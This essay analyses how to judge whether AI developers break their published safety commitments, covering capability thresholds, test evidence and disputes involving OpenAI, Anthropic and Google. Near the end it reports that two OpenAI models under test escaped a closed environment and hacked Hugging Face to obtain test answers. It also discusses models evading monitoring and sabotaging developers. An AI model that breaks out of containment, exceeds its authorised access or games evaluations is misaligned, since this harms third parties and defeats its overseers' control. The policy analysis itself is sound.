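# Deciding in advance what counts as breaking an AI safety commitment

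## What a breach criterion is and what it is made of

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. For instance, a company might promise that if a model could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until it has safeguards that match the risk, such as access limits, monitoring or protection against theft. Several governments now attach legal duties to these policies. Yet the wording of a promise is often not enough to determine whether the company kept it.

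Suppose a company promises "we will test every three months". If it last tested in January and it is now June, anyone with a calendar can find the breach. If another company promises "we will keep risk acceptable", someone has to say how much risk is acceptable, estimate how much risk the company took, and compare the two. Two honest people can do all of this and disagree about whether the company broke its promise.

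A breach criterion is the test that decides whether a commitment was broken. Every commitment has one, even if the company didn't write it down, in which case the criterion defaults to the opinion of whoever ends up judging.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long sorted norms by when their content is set. A rule is a norm whose author sets its content ex ante (before the conduct being judged), for example with a date or a number. A standard is a norm whose content a judge fills in ex post (after the conduct), when applying a word like "reasonable" or "sufficient". This version of the distinction comes from the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow, whose *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) illustrates it with water pollution. A legislature can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court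 to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was hazardous.

Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as a matter of degree, which depends on how much people know in advance rather than on the wording. If everyone expects the court to rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, then "hazardous" works almost as a rule, because a factory can look up its chemical. Similarly, a company that promises "adequate" protection against theft for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has given a standard. Once everybody knows that the auditor will use one particular published checklist, the same promise becomes close to a rule.

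Kaplow also distinguishes when the content of a law is decided from how detailed it is, two things people often confuse. A rule can be simple or very detailed, and a judge applying a standard may consider only a few facts. So a long framework is not necessarily rule-like. A framework with forty pages on testing methods still leaves its requirements to be decided afterwards if it uses "as appropriate" at each decision point.

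Writers on AI regulation use the term "principles" more often than "standards". In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a principle that the most advanced AI systems "should be safe and secure", and of a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. They also see a spectrum, and say the right place on it can differ between requirements and shift over time. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Starting with principles makes sense because people can't write good rules about something they don't yet understand.

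When a criterion was written matters, even if its wording looks firm. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies behave as if they had made certain promises years ago. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause development if an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The author argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause. But the author wrote the condition already knowing how models had behaved, and a company can reply that in 2020 it would have written something narrower. The post also shows why a dated text is useful, since people get used to things and, without an earlier record, nobody can prove that the standard changed.

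### The parts of a criterion

Most safety frameworks rest on what their designers call if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, gives the form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. These commitments appeal for political reasons as much as technical ones. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who thinks they will never arrive can both sign, since the second person expects to do little more than the testing.

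A company breaks an if-then commitment only when the "if" is true and the company has not done the "then". More precisely, a breach occurs when four conditions all hold: the commitment covers the model, the model has met the trigger, the company has not made the required response by the deadline, and no exception applies. If any one of these is in doubt, it is uncertain whether there was a breach, unless another is clearly false.

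This mattered in practice at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Looking back on two and a half years of its own framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that the capability levels it had set in advance proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come near a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It put the stricter safeguards in place anyway. By the logic above, it therefore did not breach its commitment to those safeguards, whether or not the models had passed the threshold. Had it left them out, neither the company nor its critics could have shown whether there was a breach.

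The four conditions determine when a promise is broken. A working criterion must also specify what counts as proof, who decides, who may rewrite the promise and what follows from a breach. The wordings in this table are invented for illustration.

| Part | What it settles | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models and activities the promise covers | Every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation | "Our most advanced models" |
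| Trigger | What brings the duty into force | A score above 80% on a named test | "Meaningful help" to a weapon-maker |
| Evidence | Which observations count, and how testers gather them | A listed set of tests, with a stated number of attempts | "Suitable evaluations" |
| Required response | What the company must then do | No release outside the company | "Appropriate mitigations" |
| Deadline | By when | Within 30 days of the test result | "Promptly" |
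| Exceptions | When the duty lapses | A closed list | "Unless circumstances require otherwise" |
| Adjudicator | Who decides whether there was a breach | A named outside auditor | Not stated |
| Power to amend | Who may change the promise, and how | Changes bind only models begun after publication | "We may update this policy" |
| Consequence | What follows from a breach | A fine of a stated size | Not stated |

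Earlier lists are shorter. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, names five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It advises companies drafting a policy, but someone judging a policy afterwards needs finer divisions. "Accountability", for example, covers verification, outside criticism and changes to the policy, and a company could be exact about one of these and say nothing about the others.

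Scope and trigger are easy to confuse because either can be expressed as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the amount of computation used to train a model should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models worth examining, while a capability threshold (a described level of ability) can trigger further safety measures. In the table, computation belongs under scope and capability under trigger, since a very large model is not necessarily dangerous.

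Each part can be fixed in advance or left open independently of the others. The Carnegie Endowment primer compares two early frameworks that differed in this way. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named the capability levels that would call for action and listed possible mitigations, but did not match them to levels; the company would decide case by case. OpenAI's first framework specified the response much more tightly. The company would score models from "low" to "critical" in several categories of risk and release only those that scored "medium" or below once mitigations were in place. A dispute would therefore probably have been about whether Google DeepMind had done enough, or about the score OpenAI had given a model.

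The mixture can occur within a single sentence. The primer's example trigger is an AI that gives a malicious person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. The notes don't specify how much damage would count as catastrophic, so two assessors could agree on every experimental result and still disagree on that point.

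Even "we will test every three months" specifies little beyond a fixed deadline. A company could meet every deadline by asking its oldest model ten easy questions each quarter. The deadline is useful for identifying a company that didn't test at all, but the promise doesn't specify the scope or evidence needed to judge whether a company tested properly.

### From company policy to legal duty

The first company frameworks date from the autumn of 2023. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* records that the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year and committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic told the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn that these levels had an ["if-then structure"].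 OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared writing the policy to "building the airplane while flying it", since the company would have to act on many provisions before it could reasonably specify others.

The idea spread to much of the industry in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and to assess whether a model had breached them. They also promised not to develop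 or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the thresholds.

The Seoul commitments use "breach" in a different sense from "breach criterion". In them, a model breaches a threshold by being too dangerous. This triggers a duty for the company but is not wrongdoing by it. The company breaks its commitment only if it then fails to do what it promised. It is clearer to say that a model "crosses" a threshold and to keep "breach" for a company breaking its commitment.

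The signatories made both kinds of promise set out at the start. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, which anyone could check. They also promised to keep risk below a level that they themselves deemed intolerable. Under the agreed text, they may go on developing and deploying a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, so each company judges its own compliance. The text ends with a note that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the signatories did not specify who would assess this or from what evidence. They also kept the power to change their approach, provided they give public reasons.

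All of this was voluntary. In 2025 and 2026, governments began to require developers to write and publish the kind of framework they had previously written by choice. Anthropic names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as examples. The change mostly affects the last part in the table, the consequence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company in California can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what constitutes a violation remains legally unclear. The criterion for a breach is still largely whatever the company wrote.

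### Two ways for a criterion to go wrong

Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless conduct and underinclusive when it lets harmful conduct through. A breach criterion can have either fault. A company that promises quarterly tests breaks its promise if it runs one four days late, even if it has not altered the model since the last test and nothing dangerous happens. If the company instead tests on the right day but with clumsy prompts, the model does poorly, and the company releases it, the promise is kept even when a more patient user gets from the model what the testers could not.

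Many of the problems with a breach criterion come from the evidence. A model may seem to lack an ability that better prompting, extra training or more tools would have revealed. It may also seem to have an ability when it has only memorised similar tasks from its training data. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes both problems and, for the first, suggests giving skilled researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can out of the model. Tests are also generally easier than the real task, so a poor score can suggest that a model is well short of the dangerous ability, but a good score does not show that the model has it. The primer therefore suggests that developers build in a buffer by setting the trigger early, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

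A buffer reduces the number of missed dangers but increases the number of false alarms. With a buffer, a company can skip the required safeguards, cause no harm, and truthfully say that its model was not yet dangerous. It has still broken its promise, because it promised to act before the danger arrived. The criterion deliberately covers some cases that are not dangerous, as a speed limit does. People will tolerate only so many of these cases, and METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms.

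Open wording does not remove either error, because an adjudicator who is free to excuse the four-day delay and condemn the clumsy test can also get either case wrong. If the adjudicator is the company, its mistakes would probably lean towards finding no breach. Some wordings hardly permit any other finding. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. A company that has promised to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The scoring took judgement, and it covers what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do. But outsiders judging whether a company has breached a commitment have to rely mostly on what it wrote down.

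## How capability thresholds are worded and found to be crossed

Companies word their capability thresholds as descriptions of what a model can do, but they learn about a model mostly from test scores, so somebody has to decide which scores would show that the model fits the description. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline as what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, but it does not define "meaningful". It also cannot test for the capability directly, because that would mean helping novices to build weapons. Instead, it tests related abilities, such as whether the model can troubleshoot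 laboratory work, and infers from the results whether the model has the capability.

### From a test score to a finding at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold in each. Before releasing a model, the company runs a set of automated tests. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that hardly ever refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

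Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group considers the scores, but its finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

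| Step | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which models to test | Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release | Whether some other change has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold |
| Running automated tests | An indicative threshold for each test | Which tests to run, and how hard to push the model |
| Reporting | A Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group | Which observations are worth adding to the scores |
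| Looking further | Nothing | Whether to order a deep dive, and what it should include |
| Making the finding | The description of the capability | Whether the evidence fits the description |

Although the score is fixed, the group has discretion over what to conclude from it. If every score falls short of its indicative threshold, the group "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability, or it may keep investigating. If a score passes its indicative threshold, the text doesn't require the group to find that the model has crossed the capability threshold. The framework also doesn't state the indicative thresholds, so outsiders can't learn them from it.

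There is a good reason for this, because a test can turn out to be broken. OpenAI gives the soundness of a test's method as an example of what the group should consider. A grading error shouldn't lead a company to impose costly safeguards or to skip them. But an outsider who learns that a model passed an indicative threshold and that the group found no crossing can't tell from the text whether the group had a good reason or chose the finding that suited the company.

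OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is more numerical, but a crossing can only be confirmed late. A model meets the threshold by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time anyone could confirm it, AI research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months. So OpenAI pairs it with a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which should appear earlier but isn't defined numerically.

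The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework divided the work in much the same way. It described "critical capability levels" in words, and testers set alert thresholds, which are scores meant to warn that a model might reach a level before the next round of testing. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 relied more on outcomes. Meta would treat a model as critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios, and as high-risk if it gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta's wording is harder to turn into a test, because to judge whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario, an assessor must also know what every other available tool can do.

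### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates research and development, including research on AI itself. The fear is that such a system could speed up AI progress until people can no longer check what they are building. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines either that its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or that there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automated research. It defines competitive cost as within a factor of five, so if those people cost a billion dollars a year, models that could do all their work for five billion would still count.

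Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, and illustrates it with arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers train models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, and because the gains multiply, that takes a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at double the rate multiplies it by *g*². To reach 81 if computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a single year. An eighteenfold scaleup, twice the normal ninefold, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate of progress.

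Anthropic reached this definition in stages. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. When Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April, it explained that the phrase could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic meant the rate of progress, which would not necessarily double if researchers became twice as productive.

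Anthropic presented this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the choice between the two meanings could have decided whether the threshold was found to be crossed. Early in 2026, the company asked sixteen of its technical staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their median estimate was 100 percent, or a doubling. Those estimates would have put the company right at the threshold if it had been about productivity, but they do little to show whether the company reached it under the meaning Anthropic chose.

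In April, Anthropic had compared the current rate of progress only with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. If progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year for some unrelated reason, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has fitted two years of progress into one (3 × 3 = 9). This satisfies the doubling test, even though progress is no faster than before. The July version, 3.4, therefore adds a second comparison, with the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In this example, that comparison shows no acceleration, so the threshold is not met.

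Anthropic defends the addition by saying that the threshold should identify when AI systems start rapidly improving AI systems, and that steady progress is a reason to expect more steady progress. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument seems reasonable to me, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross, about five weeks before the company had to report whether it had crossed it.

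The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that Anthropic's threshold definitions began as simple statements and have become more specific. Applying them still requires judgment. Under the July wording, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and decide whether it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause of the change. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the doubling had not happened but, as SiliconANGLE reported, wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to show how capable they were.

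### Ruling out a threshold by asking the staff

Anthropic had already faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Its policy then had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Testers had chosen "rule-out" scores for several sets of tasks. A model that scored below the rule-out score clearly lacked the ability, while one that scored above it needed further examination.

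Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, just above the cut-off of 0.6. The company therefore also asked 18 members of its technical staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool, to spend more than two hours each trying the model on their own work. It decided that it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 believed the model had crossed the threshold, and their median estimate was a twofold boost.

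By the time of Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests had saturated, and Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff. This time the survey included people who were not heavy users, and Anthropic set no rule-out score for it. Respondents judged whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

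Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final count as none out of 16. It described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model". On its policy page, Anthropic wrote that ruling out this threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

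An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher about the evidence. METR pointed out that the survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 percent. The survey's title mentioned the threshold, and a heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers. Only the five people whose answers implied more risk received follow-up questions, and one of them never directly answered the original question. METR published two versions of its review and recommends the original, which does not account for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

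METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. So the finding was probably right, but the evidence Anthropic published was not enough to establish it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought the release defensible but complained of "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions".

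Anthropic could have avoided part of this criticism by keeping the survey rule it used for Opus 4.5. Five out of 16 is fewer than half, and the median productivity estimate was again a doubling, so under that rule the raw answers would have ruled out the threshold without any follow-up. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked somewhat different questions. The earlier rule would also have been lenient, since seven of the 16 could have said that the model was ready without changing the result.

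### Treating doubt as a crossing

Besides using the survey, Anthropic promised when it released Opus 4.5 that it would write the report AI R&D-4 called for whenever a later model was clearly more capable. The report had to argue that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic explained that this would let it comply "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It wrote such a report for Opus 4.6 and judged the risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible".

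If a company treats a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule out the danger, unclear evidence favours applying the extra safeguards. Under a rule that requires tests to show that a model is dangerous, the same evidence would favour releasing it without them. Anthropic put a version of the "cannot rule out" default into its policy in October 2024. The revision made the default stricter but left the type of evidence more open, because it replaced reliance on prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

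OpenAI's framework has no general default of this kind. It commits the company to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before a formal finding. The company went further in practice in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

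OpenAI had not found that Astra could do either. It still imposed stricter security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it announced a firm finding that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model along with its *Safety overview* (2026). People disagree about what the Critical level required of the company in the meantime.

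The default is easiest to keep when the company has to do little in response. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to write a report and maintain its existing security measures. At OpenAI's Critical level, the listed response is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company that would have to halt development has a much stronger reason to decide that it can rule the threshold out.

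Some doubt also remains in almost every finding. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for developing novel chemical and biological weapons, and kept its existing biological safeguards. A default that treated any doubt as a crossing would apply to nearly every new model, so a company has to say how much doubt counts. METR suggested that Anthropic's survey offer an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent. Neither company's default includes such a figure.

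### Why a numerical cut-off does not settle the matter

A company could write a number into the commitment itself, as xAI did in the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 1 in 2. xAI planned to add further thresholds. An outsider with the results could quickly check both conditions. But the two figures measure how a model behaves, not how much harm it could help someone do, so they don't replace a capability threshold.

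It is often unclear what number to set as a capability threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a set of questions about unusual biological engineering. Biologists with doctorates scored 14 percent on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored about 60 percent on the full set. Anthropic could not say what score would correspond to helping somebody develop a new weapon, so it treated the result as a weak signal and did not count it as strong evidence that the model fell below the threshold.

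Even with the right cut-off, luck affects the result. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half the tasks in a test, and a model's true success rate is 45 percent, which should fall short. If each task is an independent trial, the chance that the model solves at least 10 out of 20 is the sum of C(20, *k*) × 0.45^*k* × 0.55^(20−*k*) for *k* from 10 to 20, or about 41 percent. With 200 tasks, the chance of solving at least half falls to about 9 percent. A model with a true rate of 55 percent, which should reach the threshold, has about a 25 percent chance of falling short on the 20-task test. If the promise were worded "more than half" instead of "at least half", the 45 percent model would reach the threshold on the 20-task test about 25 percent of the time instead of 41.

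One Anthropic capability test had 45 hard software problems and a cut-off of more than half, or 22.5. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average. Averaging over repeated runs removes most of the luck in any single run, but not the luck in which problems were included. A different 45 problems of the same kind could easily have moved the result by two or three, which is more than the 1.26 by which the model fell short.

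Testers also have to choose how to turn many attempts into one score. If a model solves a task in 5 percent of attempts, it will solve it at least once in 30 attempts about 79 percent of the time. A cut-off therefore means little unless it specifies whether to count the average or the best attempt. Scaffolding, the software around the model, can matter as much. In an Anthropic test of speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold, just short of the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic estimated would take an expert about 8 hours. With an experimental scaffold, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic estimated would take an expert about 40 hours.

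A saturated test can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but testers can still compare the model with one they have already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risks the company had already assessed. This comparison no longer works when a company builds its most capable model yet, which is when the finding matters most.

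Contamination, when a model has memorised test answers from its training data, is hard to prevent. Anthropic removed training documents that matched its test questions, but found that reworded questions and solutions remained. On one competition mathematics problem, Opus 4.5's working produced two numbers that add up to 60,671, but it then gave the answer as 237. That answer was correct but did not follow from the working, which Anthropic took as a sign of memorisation.

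OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Because the benchmark could not measure ability beyond that score, and because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra took control of the targeted software far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

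The new set was cleaner evidence, but with only 20 items, its result could also be affected by the kind of luck described above. OpenAI could not have listed the items when it wrote the framework in April 2025, because the flaws were not yet public. That far ahead, a company can specify only how the items will be chosen, for example by taking the 20 most recent serious flaws in a given program.

The finding did not depend on either score alone. Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The Critical threshold refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI described these two. A company that wanted to avoid the finding could have argued that two is not many, but OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

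## Three disputes over whether a commitment was broken

Outsiders accused Google of breaking a published safety commitment over its 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and challenged OpenAI twice in 2026 over its Preparedness Framework. In all three disputes, the two sides mostly agreed about what the company had done but disagreed about what it had promised, because the company had left a few important words undefined.

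### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the wrong column

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated one of its models as having High capability in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it wasn't certain the model had reached that level. The model had passed the cut-offs on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability. OpenAI therefore couldn't rule the capability out, so it applied the High classification as a precaution.

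Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating brings duties, which the company set out in a table. For High cybersecurity, the table lists four entries under safeguards. One requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition.

The risk column describes two dangers. One is that cheap, automated attacks could shift the advantage from defenders to attackers. The other arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that had this ability and could also evade OpenAI's monitoring might undermine the company's efforts to track every other risk. The autonomy condition therefore appears in OpenAI's explanation of the danger but not in its list of what it must do.

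Another table in the framework covers abilities that OpenAI was still learning to measure, including long-range autonomy. In the row for that ability, OpenAI wrote that it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Because of the row it is in, this requirement might apply only to models that have long-range autonomy. Or it might be a precaution for as long as OpenAI can't measure autonomy, in which case a High rating is enough. On this broader reading, OpenAI has owed such reports since July 2025, when it first treated a model as High in biology. The column is headed "Potential response", so it's unclear whether the entry creates a duty at all.

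The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. In January, California had begun requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

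OpenAI had already responded in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy. It promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests (tests of related abilities), and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release.

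The critics' reading fits the wording better. The entry on misuse in the same column applies only "for external deployment", so OpenAI wrote conditions into that column when it wanted them. But OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk in that row that comes from the model's own aims is the one involving autonomy. A model that can't act for long on its own is unlikely to sabotage its developer.

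The framework already allowed for this argument, listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that could support safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI would make the claim in a Safeguards Report, and its internal Safety Advisory Group would decide whether the evidence was good enough. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make the case in a report, which its own reading didn't require. The difference mattered because OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which didn't happen in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

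Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of work on a computer's command line. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a company that can't rule out an ability should treat the model as having it. OpenAI had done that for cybersecurity in the same system card. Mowshowitz also reported that the model scored 77.3 percent on TerminalBench, up from 64 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI had not said what score would suggest autonomy, so outsiders couldn't tell whether 77.3 percent did.

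The other evidence was mixed. US government testers found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular tested it on attacks that required planning over several stages, the model solved none. This evidence neither shows that the model had the autonomy described in the framework nor rules it out.

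In practice, OpenAI decided the matter by releasing the model. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken the law, but he also thought it perverse that the company was being punished for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach met the Critical definition

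In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin told Nolan for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) that the breach appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical, the level at which OpenAI has to halt further development.

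A model can meet that definition either by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or by carrying out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets".

The breach probably didn't show the required breadth. The models got out of OpenAI's environment and into one other company, which is not "many" systems in any ordinary sense. Johnston himself saw a problem with "all severity levels", because the definition might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. It is also unclear whether the phrase means that the model must exploit at least one flaw at every level of severity or that it must be able to exploit almost any flaw it finds. And OpenAI did not say whether a platform like Hugging Face is a "critical system", a term that more often refers to things like power grids. However,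 the definition is about what a model can do, which may be more than it did in a single incident.

The case for novelty is stronger, because the words "many" and "all severity levels" don't apply to it. According to Johnston, the model worked independently for a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and combined several previously unknown flaws. In the risk column, OpenAI gives attacks that use such flaws as an example of novel operations. So the argument is mostly about whether the targets were hardened. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems whose hacking could lead to catastrophe, and it had intended the test environment to be closed.

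Testers have to decide whether a target is hardened before the attack, for example by checking it against a list of protections. If every successful attack proved that its target was not hardened, no model could ever reach the threshold. The models' escape therefore doesn't by itself show that the environment wasn't hardened. OpenAI later came closer to deciding in advance when experts tested Astra against a browser and an operating system that they already regarded as hardened.

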